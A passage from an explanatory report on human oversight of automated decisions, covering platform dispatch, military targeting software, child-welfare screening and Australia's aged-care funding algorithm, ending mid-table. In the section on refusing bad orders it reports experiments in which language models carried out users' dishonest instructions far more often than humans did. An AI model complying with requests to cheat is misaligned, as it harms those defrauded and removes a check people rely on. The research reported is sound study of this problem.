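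The Dutch foundation Stichting WIE International is now challenging the allocation of work itself in a collective action against Uber. Its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* claims that Uber uses unlawful automated decisions, made by machine learning trained on drivers' data, to determine who gets each ride and what the ride pays. In preliminary figures, the claimant's economists estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data earned less per hour as a result, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. If the court accepts the legal argument, Uber would probably have to rely on one of Article 22's exceptions and offer drivers a human who can reconsider a pattern of bad offers, since it could hardly have a person approve every ride.

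### Putting a person back above the driver

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive restores some of what the dispatcher did. It also creates a presumption that a worker is an employee if the platform directs and controls the work. Its main rules on algorithmic management, however, also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

The law leaves platforms free to assign jobs by program, but they must tell workers about automated systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them. Platforms must also inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing such a system or changing it substantially. A person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, as Punto Informatico's *Gig economy* explains. Workers can demand an explanation and a human review of significant decisions.

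The directive requires the platform to name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts and reasons behind a decision. The staff who oversee the automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including authority to override a decision, and the platform may not punish them for using it. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect working conditions. If a review finds that a decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or compensate the worker.

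The contact person is probably the most useful of these figures because a worker can tell her about the roadworks, but she may not be able to do anything about them. The directive requires a platform to provide somebody for workers to talk to and somebody with authority, but these could be two people who seldom speak to each other.

Only four of the 27 EU countries, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, put these rules into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, adds that unions fear some of the others will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) found that in late November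 eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft.

The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until a national law implements it. A courier in Berlin must still rely on the GDPR and argue, as the Uber drivers did, about whether a human reviewer did anything useful. *A window of opportunity at risk* criticizes the German debate for narrowing to workers' employment status. That focus is understandable because so much money depends on employment status, but employees can also be left with only an app to complain to.

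### A colonel and a list of targets

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of a war crime that she neither committed nor ordered. The prosecution must prove that a subordinate committed the crime, that she had effective control over him, that she knew or had reason to know he was committing it or about to, and that she failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or to punish him. For military commanders, the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, uses "should have known" instead of "had reason to know".

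Suppose a colonel commands a unit that conducts air strikes. A machine-learning program searches phone records and drone footage and proposes people to attack. An analyst approves or rejects each name, and a pilot carries out the strike. The program misidentifies a schoolteacher as a fighter, and the strike kills him.

Effective control means the practical ability to prevent or punish a subordinate's crimes. The colonel has it over the analyst and the pilot, whether a person or a program proposed the name. She may also be able to switch off the program, but she can't punish it, and it isn't legally a subordinate, because it can't commit a crime. If the analyst and the pilot believed, after a careful check, that the teacher was a fighter, neither has committed a war crime, so the colonel isn't liable under the doctrine. She could still be liable for her own conduct, for example if she ordered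 strikes on everyone above a certain score without caring whether they were civilians. A prosecutor would have to prove that she had the criminal intent herself.

The knowledge requirement becomes harder to apply. Suppose tests have shown that one in ten of the program's proposals is wrong. The colonel knows that some innocent people will be on the list, and it would be very strange for the law to ignore this. But she can't infer from the error rate that her subordinates are committing crimes, because the analysts are there to find the errors. If she learned that the analysts approved names without looking at the evidence, she would have reason to know that they were launching attacks without regard to whether the targets were civilians. She would then have to inquire further.

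This question arose in practice in April 2024, when the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on the Israeli military's Lavender system in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. He quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said that the machine-learning system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the army knew that roughly 10% of the identifications were errors. The military disputed this account, saying that the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to check each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the military's records. If the officers' account is right, commanders who knew about the 20-second checks would struggle to claim they had no reason to ask questions.

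That leaves the duty to prevent or punish. The colonel could suspend the program, require a second source for every name or limit how many names an analyst handles in a shift. A court would ask which measures were reasonable and within her power at the time. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what he could do from another country. A colonel who couldn't inspect a supplier's model might make a similar argument, but it would hardly excuse her for not talking to her own analysts. To punish anyone, she would also have to find out who approved the name and what he saw when he approved it.

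Command responsibility therefore works tolerably well for misconduct by people using software that proposes targets, but poorly when they act properly on a wrong proposal. The second case is close to the situation Matthias had in mind when he described the responsibility gap. The people who chose the program, accepted the one-in-ten error rate and decided how many analysts to assign may outrank the colonel or work for a ministry, and the doctrine was not designed to cover procurement.

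### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Directive 3000.09, which the US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) reissued in January 2023, covers some of those earlier choices. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

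The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, so a ship's defences may fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. The colonel's program would not be an autonomous weapon, because the analyst chooses the target. That distinction is a weakness in the directive if the analyst has only 20 seconds to choose. An unarmed program that proposes targets may influence more deaths than an autonomous weapon, yet it would not go through the same senior review.

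In *Transforming in Contact*, an opinion article in a journal published at Fort Leavenworth, Samuel (2026) argues for tying responsibility more firmly to individuals. He proposes requiring a named civilian, such as an under secretary, to authorise the use of lethal autonomy. Agencies would also draw up tables showing who has authority over each type of system and who should handle problems. The accountable officers in Australian defence policy rest on a similar idea. Samuel also wants fallback procedures for when communications fail. These would be difficult to write, because armed forces most want autonomy when a unit can't reach the civilian who must authorise it.

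In early 2026, the Department of War and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier may refuse certain military uses of its product. The department wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. The department replied that the government should decide on lawful military use. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

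The department has a point about accountability. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and Loi and Spielkamp object to suppliers governing through software even when the suppliers' principles are good. But refusing to supply a product is different from secretly changing how it works, and the department could still buy from someone else. The maker of a model may also know more about its failures than the general who wants to use it, and in an ordinary chain of command, commanders would expect a subordinate with that knowledge to speak up.

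### Who will refuse a bad order?

Subordinates act as a check on their superiors because they can refuse. Soldiers must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, and under the Rome Statute they generally can't use such an order as a defence. An official who wants to cheat needs other people to go along with it, and some of them may object, leak or resign.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested what happens when a machine takes the subordinate's place. In their basic task, participants reported the result of a die roll they had seen, and higher reports earned more money. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine. Of these, about three-quarters were honest if they wrote explicit rules for the machine, about half if they chose its training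 data, and only 12% to 16% if they set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

The likely explanation is that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without telling it or even ordering it. This is a concern with allocation systems because organisations normally configure them by setting a goal. For example, a manager can give more weight to fast deliveries without telling anyone to ride through a red light.

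In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a large language model. Human agents carried out fully dishonest instructions roughly 25% to 40% of the time, while the models did so roughly 60% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the task. Participants did not consistently ask the models to cheat more. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the agents reported income for tax. Warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it, and they worked best when they prohibited the specific form of cheating in the user's instructions.

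The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones, which companies have trained differently. The human agents were also strangers doing a small online job. An employee worried about paying her rent, or a soldier under fire, might refuse much less often. The experiments nevertheless show that an organisation can lose the chance of a refusal when it replaces a clerk with a program, even if the clerk had never refused anything before.

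The loss may be greater when programs also give orders to one another. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) ask what the chain of command is when an organisation's AI agents act in conflict. They point out that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it.

A dispatch program cannot refuse an order, so stopping a bad one depends on the couriers, whose refusals have less effect than they did with a human dispatcher. Some gig workers told Human Rights Watch that bonuses, ratings and other pressures pushed them to accept orders for unsafe work. Even without such pressure, a program can keep offering a job until someone accepts it. If ten couriers are near a dangerous job and each independently has an 80% chance of turning it down, the chance that at least one accepts is about 89%. After four refusals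 in a row, a human dispatcher would probably ask what was wrong with the job. A program will offer it to a fifth courier unless its designers have included a rule that stops the offers after several refusals and sends the job to a person who can cancel it.

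## Does a human reviewer really decide?

Suppose the courier company adds a rule of that kind. After four refusals, the job appears on a supervisor's screen with two buttons, "cancel" and "keep offering". Most policies on automated decisions assume that someone like her, who can review and reject a program's output, makes the decision. The EU's restrictions on "solely" automated decisions and the British rules that exempt decisions with meaningful human involvement both depend on this assumption.

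The assumption is true only if the supervisor has time to look into the job and some information that the program lacked, such as why the couriers refused. She must know the work well enough to recognise a bad offer. She also needs the authority to cancel it without being penalised, as she would be if her bonus depended on completed deliveries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar list and adds that training should include cases where the output is known to be wrong. Without such cases, a reviewer may never have practised disagreeing with the program.

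### Green's two objections

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated systems. Fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful", though none of the seven defines the word precisely.

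Green first finds that little evidence supports these policies, because most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. Under automation bias, a reviewer may fail to act because the program gave no warning, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. London police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often depart from risk scores, but many do so to detain people whose scores favored release. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

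Green's second finding follows from the first. If human review doesn't work, requiring it makes faulty software look legitimate. The agency can answer its critics by pointing to the human in charge, and when something goes wrong, that person is in the moral crumple zone and takes the blame. Green would make agencies justify a system in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that their staff can oversee it, and let the public review and approve the justification.

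Ten of the 41 documents concern American risk-assessment tools that Green chose because they were controversial, so the survey is a poor guide to how common each approach is worldwide. His argument doesn't depend on how common they are, because it rests on the research about reviewers.

Defenders of human review can reply that a reviewer who catches some errors is better than no reviewer. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, had already argued that staff should be free to overrule the system, because technical faults are always a risk and every statistical model makes mistakes. Defenders can also reply that review often fails because organisations design it badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. Green partly agrees with the defenders, since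 he doesn't want to leave decisions to algorithms and would allow review where there is evidence that it works. They disagree largely about who has to produce that evidence, and whether the agency may use the system in the meantime.

### A call to the hotline

Some of the best evidence for the defenders comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose child-welfare agency began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool is a machine-learning system. Its developers fitted a statistical model to nearly 77,000 earlier reports about children. In the version used until November 2018, a new report went through these steps:

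1. A call screener took the report and looked up the family's records. State law required an investigation if the caller alleged physical or sexual abuse. For other reports, such as neglect or truancy, the county could choose.
2. The screener clicked a button, and the program estimated two risks for each child: that a court would place the child in care within two years, and that someone would report the child again. It displayed the highest score for any child on the report, from 1 to 20.
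3. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the program labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", which made investigation the default.
4. The screener could still recommend against investigating, but needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the default.
5. If the county investigated, a different caseworker visited the family and decided whether to open a case, without seeing the score.

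The label "mandatory" was inaccurate because the county did not investigate every report that received it. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the county investigated 61% of the reports labeled "mandatory" and 31% of those with low scores.

It is hard to say who made the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the call screener as making it, with a supervisor involved when the screener wanted to reject the mandatory label. The county says that only supervisors decide, after considering the screener's recommendation. A parent who asked who had sent an investigator to her door might have been told it was the screener or the supervisor.

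Allegheny County's public page on the system, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents it as still in use. Later versions predict only removal from the home. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a score of 18 to 20 currently puts a report under a "high-risk protocol" if at least one child is under 16. A score of 12 or less puts it under a "low-risk protocol" if all the children are at least seven. The software then preselects "investigate" or "don't investigate". A supervisor can change the selection, and the county says supervisors regularly do.

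In both protocols the screener sees the label instead of the number, so she can't tell whether a report only just qualified. The low-risk default probably needs closer monitoring, because a parent may complain about a needless investigation, but the county may not learn that it wrongly ignored a report until the next call.

### When the scores were wrong

During the tool's first year or so, some of the scores staff saw were wrong because a fault in the database queries returned zero for some inputs, including parts of a family's child-welfare history. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct score for each report and compared it with the one displayed. They used 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including some from before the tool was introduced, and left out cases in which staff had no choice. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

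Staff clearly used the tool. After it arrived, their investigation rate for cases that should have carried the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%, while their overall rate stayed at about 45%. But they investigated only 66% of the cases that did carry the label, and only 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

Hotline staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The caseworkers who then visited these families opened cases for more than half of the underestimated group and for 15% of the rest. Those caseworkers never saw a score, so their decisions suggest that the hotline staff had good reason to worry.

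Reviewers who only rubber-stamped the scores would not have produced these numbers. But staff still investigated more than half of the cases that were wrongly given the label, though some of those investigations may have been justified anyway. The study also compares staff decisions with the score the program should have given, so it provides less evidence about cases where a correctly calculated score was a bad prediction.

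Staff also did not need to notice that anything was broken, because a screener who had heard the caller and read the family's file could form her own view and let it outweigh the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access to the original records was a key reason for the result. They also point out that these workers had learned the job before the score was introduced, and leave open whether people hired later would do as well. The results would be more reassuring if they were repeated with those later hires.

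### Workers and the racial gap

In 2022, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues published a study of whether Allegheny's staff reduced the racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. After the county sent them corrected data, they reran every calculation and reported the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). They compared the staff's real decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a high score and no others.

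| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Staff decisions therefore had a much smaller gap than the tool alone would have produced. But the county had never proposed to run the hotline without staff, and the hypothetical policy would have led to investigations of more children of both races. A higher cut-off might have produced a different gap.

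In the original analysis, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for staff using it. With the corrected data, the tool scored 48.4% and staff 50.4%, and the researchers no longer think the data show which is more accurate. Correcting records can evidently reverse a result that an agency might have used to justify or reject automation.

The county maintains that the tool reduced racial disparities, but it is making a different comparison, between staff who have the tool and staff before they had it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) reports that the tool and the changes introduced with it removed 32% of the racial gap in investigations, but doesn't mark that result as statistically significant. A separate analysis found a statistically significant reduction of 46%. In Stapleton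 and colleagues' corrected figures, the gap fell only from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 after.

Staff who see an algorithm's score may well make better decisions than staff who don't, and better decisions than the score alone would produce. *Better Together?* (2025) supports the first comparison. In its field experiment, giving child-protection workers access to an algorithm's scores narrowed the racial gap in investigations among children with low scores.

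### Recruiters, cadets and clinicians

Recent experiments in other fields are less encouraging. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice. Some got advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarizing the research, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

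These professionals rejected nearly half of the recommendations, so they weren't rubber-stamping, but their rejections didn't target the unfair system. One likely reason is that discrimination rarely shows in a single case. A recruiter who sees a program prefer one man to one woman can't tell what it would do with a hundred such pairs, whereas an Allegheny screener could compare a low score with an alarming phone call. The authoriser or the rule-writer has to look at the hundred pairs together.

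*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with members of the public. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to discount correct advice, a mistake called algorithm aversion. The cadets' low figure is encouraging, but it may not apply to an analyst with 20 seconds for each target.

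Observations of real offices have also found reviewers who resist automated scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. They did not object in principle to using the tool, but when they disagreed with a score, they said that it relied too much on the past or lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it.

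The evidence on judges is harder to interpret. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, cites a study in which judges followed a tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and another in which some judges did better than the algorithm. It also cites a review of 22 observational studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias. These findings don't support a confident conclusion about how well judges oversee such tools in general.

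### What changes a reviewer's behaviour

Showing people a score changes what they do, as the jump from 58% to 71% in Allegheny indicates, but the effect can fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. Making the AI fairer did not change how often the European professionals followed it.

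Reviewers seem to rely less on a tool when they have better information from elsewhere. Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a Colorado study in which this happened among staff using a similar tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely too heavily on a machine, and that having to answer to others makes them rely on it less. Explanations of the machine's output have a mixed record, because they can mislead users as well as inform them.

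Another approach is to show the reviewer fewer predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians saw either all of an AI's predictions or only some. Withholding some reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but it increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a real problem. Perhaps clinicians who are used to warnings assume nothing is wrong when they don't see one.

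Reviewers who are formally allowed to disagree with a score may still defer to it. Allegheny's staff had that permission, but in interviews that the county itself cites, some felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. They also didn't know how the tool weighed its data. A contributor to Tech Policy Press argues that relying on automation becomes rational when the burden of questioning it outweighs the apparent benefit of checking. A reviewer who defers for that reason may be competent, and more training won't change her mind. Her employer could reduce the burden by giving her time and by not counting overrides against her.

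### The AI Act's two duties

The EU's AI Act turns some of these conditions into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes being able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider is also expected to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

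Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It makes sense to give the deployer this duty, because a software company can supply an override button but can't decide how many cases each reviewer has to handle in a day.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or expressly protects a reviewer from a manager who dislikes overrides. "Necessary support" could be read to cover both. The Platform Work Directive is clearer, since it forbids platforms to punish staff for overriding a decision. Deployers may also treat a training slide about automation bias as sufficient, since it costs much less than a lighter caseload.

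The Act doesn't cover programs that merely carry out rules written by people, so much of the software that courts and welfare agencies use to allocate work would fall outside these duties. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and benefits from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, someone rejected by a recruitment system must rely mainly on the GDPR, as the Uber drivers did.

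### Telling real review from a signature

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject, cannot show on its own whether they really decide, though an auditor would probably start with it. Suppose a program produces 1,000 results and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 50 has an override rate of 5%. So does one who rejects 50 at random, though on average she catches only two or three errors and rejects 47 or 48 correct results. A rate near zero might mean that the reviewer is not paying attention, that the program is very good, or that she is not allowed to overrule it. The European professionals had a rate of 45%, and their overrides did not protect anyone from the biased system.

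The override rate also depends on how overrides are counted. Allegheny County says it investigated 61% of the reports given its mandatory label over the life of the tool's first version, and 63% in the first full year. De-Arteaga and colleagues give 66%, and a study cited by the county puts the share that supervisors overrode at about a quarter. These sources cover different periods and leave out different cases, so an auditor should ask what counts as an override before comparing two offices.

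Comparing how often reviewers reject wrong outputs with how often they reject right ones gives better evidence of real review than either rate alone. In Allegheny, staff declined to investigate 43% of the cases that carried the label by mistake and 34% of all the cases that carried it. An agency could make a similar comparison without waiting for a database fault by inserting test cases with deliberately wrong outputs and intercepting the results before they affect anyone.

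An audit of how often reviewers correct an AI's mistakes needs a fair benchmark. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) provides one in a study of reviewers who checked requests for court rulings against people who had not responded to a claim. It compared how often assisted reviewers corrected the AI's mistakes with how often unassisted reviewers got the same items right. The assisted group tended to do slightly worse on those items. Without the unassisted group, an auditor couldn't have told whether the AI had misled reviewers or the cases were difficult.

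Time per case can mislead as well. Twenty seconds is too short to investigate a person, but it may be enough to confirm that a form lacks a signature. A typical Allegheny report takes 30 to 60 minutes to process, but that figure doesn't show how long the supervisor spends on it before approving the outcome. Averages also hide how time is divided among cases. A reviewer who approves 90 cases in ten seconds each and spends an hour on each of ten others averages about six minutes per case, and that average doesn't show whether those ten were the ones that needed attention.

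Auditors might also check whether reviewers look for more information, though not looking does not necessarily mean they are rubber-stamping the score. In a survey of Allegheny's screeners, more than 60% said they rarely or never searched further when a score was high. Most said that the score already used the same data or that they had completed their searches earlier in the process.

Written reasons are useful if the reviewer writes them for the case in front of her, though she can also paste in the same sentence every time. Allegheny County documents and reviews overrides of the mandatory label, so it can learn from them. But if only disagreement requires an explanation, reviewers can get through their cases more easily by agreeing. An agency could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed, and check whether she mentions anything that wasn't already on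 the screen.

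## What happens when officials may not overrule the result?

Since November 2025, a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much public money an older person in Australia's aged care system gets for help at home. By law, neither the assessor who interviews the person nor the delegate who signs the decision may replace the result. An auditor would therefore learn nothing from the override rate, which is always zero.

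### Eight levels of funding

Suppose an 84-year-old widow has fallen twice in her bathroom and has begun forgetting to take her tablets. She applies to Support at Home, Australia's federal programme that pays for care outside nursing homes. An assessor interviews her about her physical, cognitive and social needs and enters the answers in a structured digital form. The assessor probably works for one of the organisations that share A$1.5 billion in five-year assessment contracts, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

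One algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level, and another sets the widow's priority in the queue. The audit office describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. A delegate with the formal power to approve assessments signs the result. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* explains that the assessor still helps prepare her support plan and can approve some services, but only within the limits of the program's result.

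Level 1 pays A$10,731 a year and level 8 pays A$78,106, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level changes an applicant's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The priority category affects how long applicants wait. One family complained that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

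### Why the government removed the override

The government wanted consistent treatment. The health department has also said that aged care money is limited and that standard rules share it more fairly. The argument is reasonable, because if one assessor raises sympathetic applicants by a level and another never does, two people with the same needs get different care. An extra A$20,000 for one person would almost pay for two others at level 1. Overrides also don't always favour the person being assessed, as Green's evidence on American judges and risk scores showed.

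The algorithm assigns the same level to the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers about the same woman. An assessor on the phone can't watch her get out of her chair, and an official told a Senate committee that about 24% of assessments took place by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

The rules themselves may also be wrong. According to the Hindustan Times article, the best way to develop such a tool is to find out what care people with different needs require, and then whether that care produces good results. The article found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support each pattern of answers called for. The tool also combines 11 separately validated questionnaires, each with its own error rate. If each were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be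 right for only about 57% of applicants. In practice, some errors will cancel out and many won't move anyone to a different level, but some will, and an assessor who notices such an error can't correct the result.

Assessors complained that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. Her objection is especially notable because she does not oppose structured assessment itself.

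Officials knew before Support at Home began that they would need to explain the lack of an override. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) includes an email dated 14 October 2025, 18 days before the launch, with the subject line "Dot points on override". According to Aged Care Guide, a Senate hearing later revealed that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout, and that the department had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override.

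The department disputes the impression that it did no testing. It cites 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that it used to adjust the funding algorithm. Both accounts could be true if the department tested the questions and earlier versions of the rules but did not test the arrangement it launched, in which assessors could not overrule the result.

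### What happened when people asked for a review

About 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment by the time of the Hindustan Times article. Aged Care Guide gives outcomes for 541 requests. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the decisions they either affirmed or altered. People with strong cases are more likely to request a review and persist with it, so this percentage is not the tool's error rate. Some of the 215 may have withdrawn because they gave up. Applicants often don't know the reasoning behind their level, and the process can be slow and stressful.

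The figures also don't separate cases where an assessor entered a wrong answer from cases where the answers were right but the rule gave a poor result. The assessor or her employer should explain the first kind of error, and whoever wrote the rule should explain the second. If nearly all of the 132 were input errors, the government's case for the algorithm would be much stronger than its critics allow.

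### The Ombudsman's findings

In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He called the tool a "technological black box" because the public had no adequate explanation of how answers became results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, eleven months after the launch, but Anderson was not yet sure that outside experts could use the information to reproduce anyone's result.

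He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, the automated scheme that miscalculated welfare debts. The first was that people should be able to challenge an automated decision, get a plain explanation of it and look up the rules behind it. The second was that a body should monitor and audit such decisions.

The department had also not enforced the quality-control terms in its contracts or checked that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian. This weakens the argument from consistency, since the algorithm's results depend on what those assessors enter.

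Anderson's most damaging remark, as reported by Orange City Life, was that the department had not understood important parts of its own legal framework, and perhaps still did not. He also said it had not known what kind of framework it was supposed to set up. A department can defend a ban on overrides as a deliberate trade of flexibility for fairness, but that is harder if its officials did not understand the rules they had drafted.

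The investigation did not test whether the funding levels were clinically correct or establish how often people got the wrong level. Orange City Life reports that Anderson considers many outcomes inappropriate, but nobody can yet say reliably how many.

One of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, which does not commit it to any action, and pointed to a narrower procedure for escalating complex cases.

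### A bill and a narrower promise

Parliament had already considered a broader remedy. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced a bill to let assessors vary the tool's results on clinical grounds. It would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment, HelloCare (2026) reports. The Senate passed the bill by early July, although the governing Labor party voted against it. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, then promised that the government would devise its own form of oversight (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). Labor later moved to shut down debate on the bill, which stalled, Aged Care Insite reports.

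Under the procedure the government announced in July, assessors who think a result is wrong can refer it to the department. Anderson doubted this was enough. On 16 October the government announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

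The bill and the government's route differ in who can act. The bill would let the assessor who had seen the widow's bathroom raise the widow's level herself, while the government's route would require the case to count as exceptional. Critics worry that the algorithm generally underestimates cognitive and safety needs. If they are right, the case of a forgetful woman who falls would not be exceptional, and the government's route may do little for her.

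In late November a Senate committee sided with Anderson. Its interim report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the committee also blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care.

### From "must" to "may"

Anderson had encountered nearly the reverse problem a year earlier, in unemployment benefits. The law gave officials discretion, but the program included no step where they could use it. He describes the case in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

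The framework penalises job seekers who fail to meet "mutual obligations" such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and the agency Services Australia pays or cancels the benefits. Someone who fails repeatedly enters a "Penalty Zone", where a third failure costs her four weeks' payment, about A$1,430 at 2025 rates for a job seeker with a partner. She must then reapply.

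Before a cancellation, a Services Australia official considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official thought not, she recorded the failure, and the program cancelled the payment immediately. Until April 2022 this matched the law, under which DEWR's secretary "must" impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancelling was the right response. For example, they might spare someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

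Nobody changed the program, and the officials did not start asking the second question. Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people lost their payments this way. Anderson concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. No official had considered these people's circumstances, though some of them might have lost the money anyway if one had.

### Who knew about the missing step

| Date | What people knew or did |
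|---|---|
| April 2021 | Services Australia asks DEWR about the removal of "must" and calls a meeting "critically important". DEWR says it intends no change to existing processes. |
| April 2022 | The new wording takes effect. The program stays the same. |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue raise the problem. |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice. |
| July 2024 | DEWR's secretary pauses the cancellations without announcing it. |
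| November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman. |

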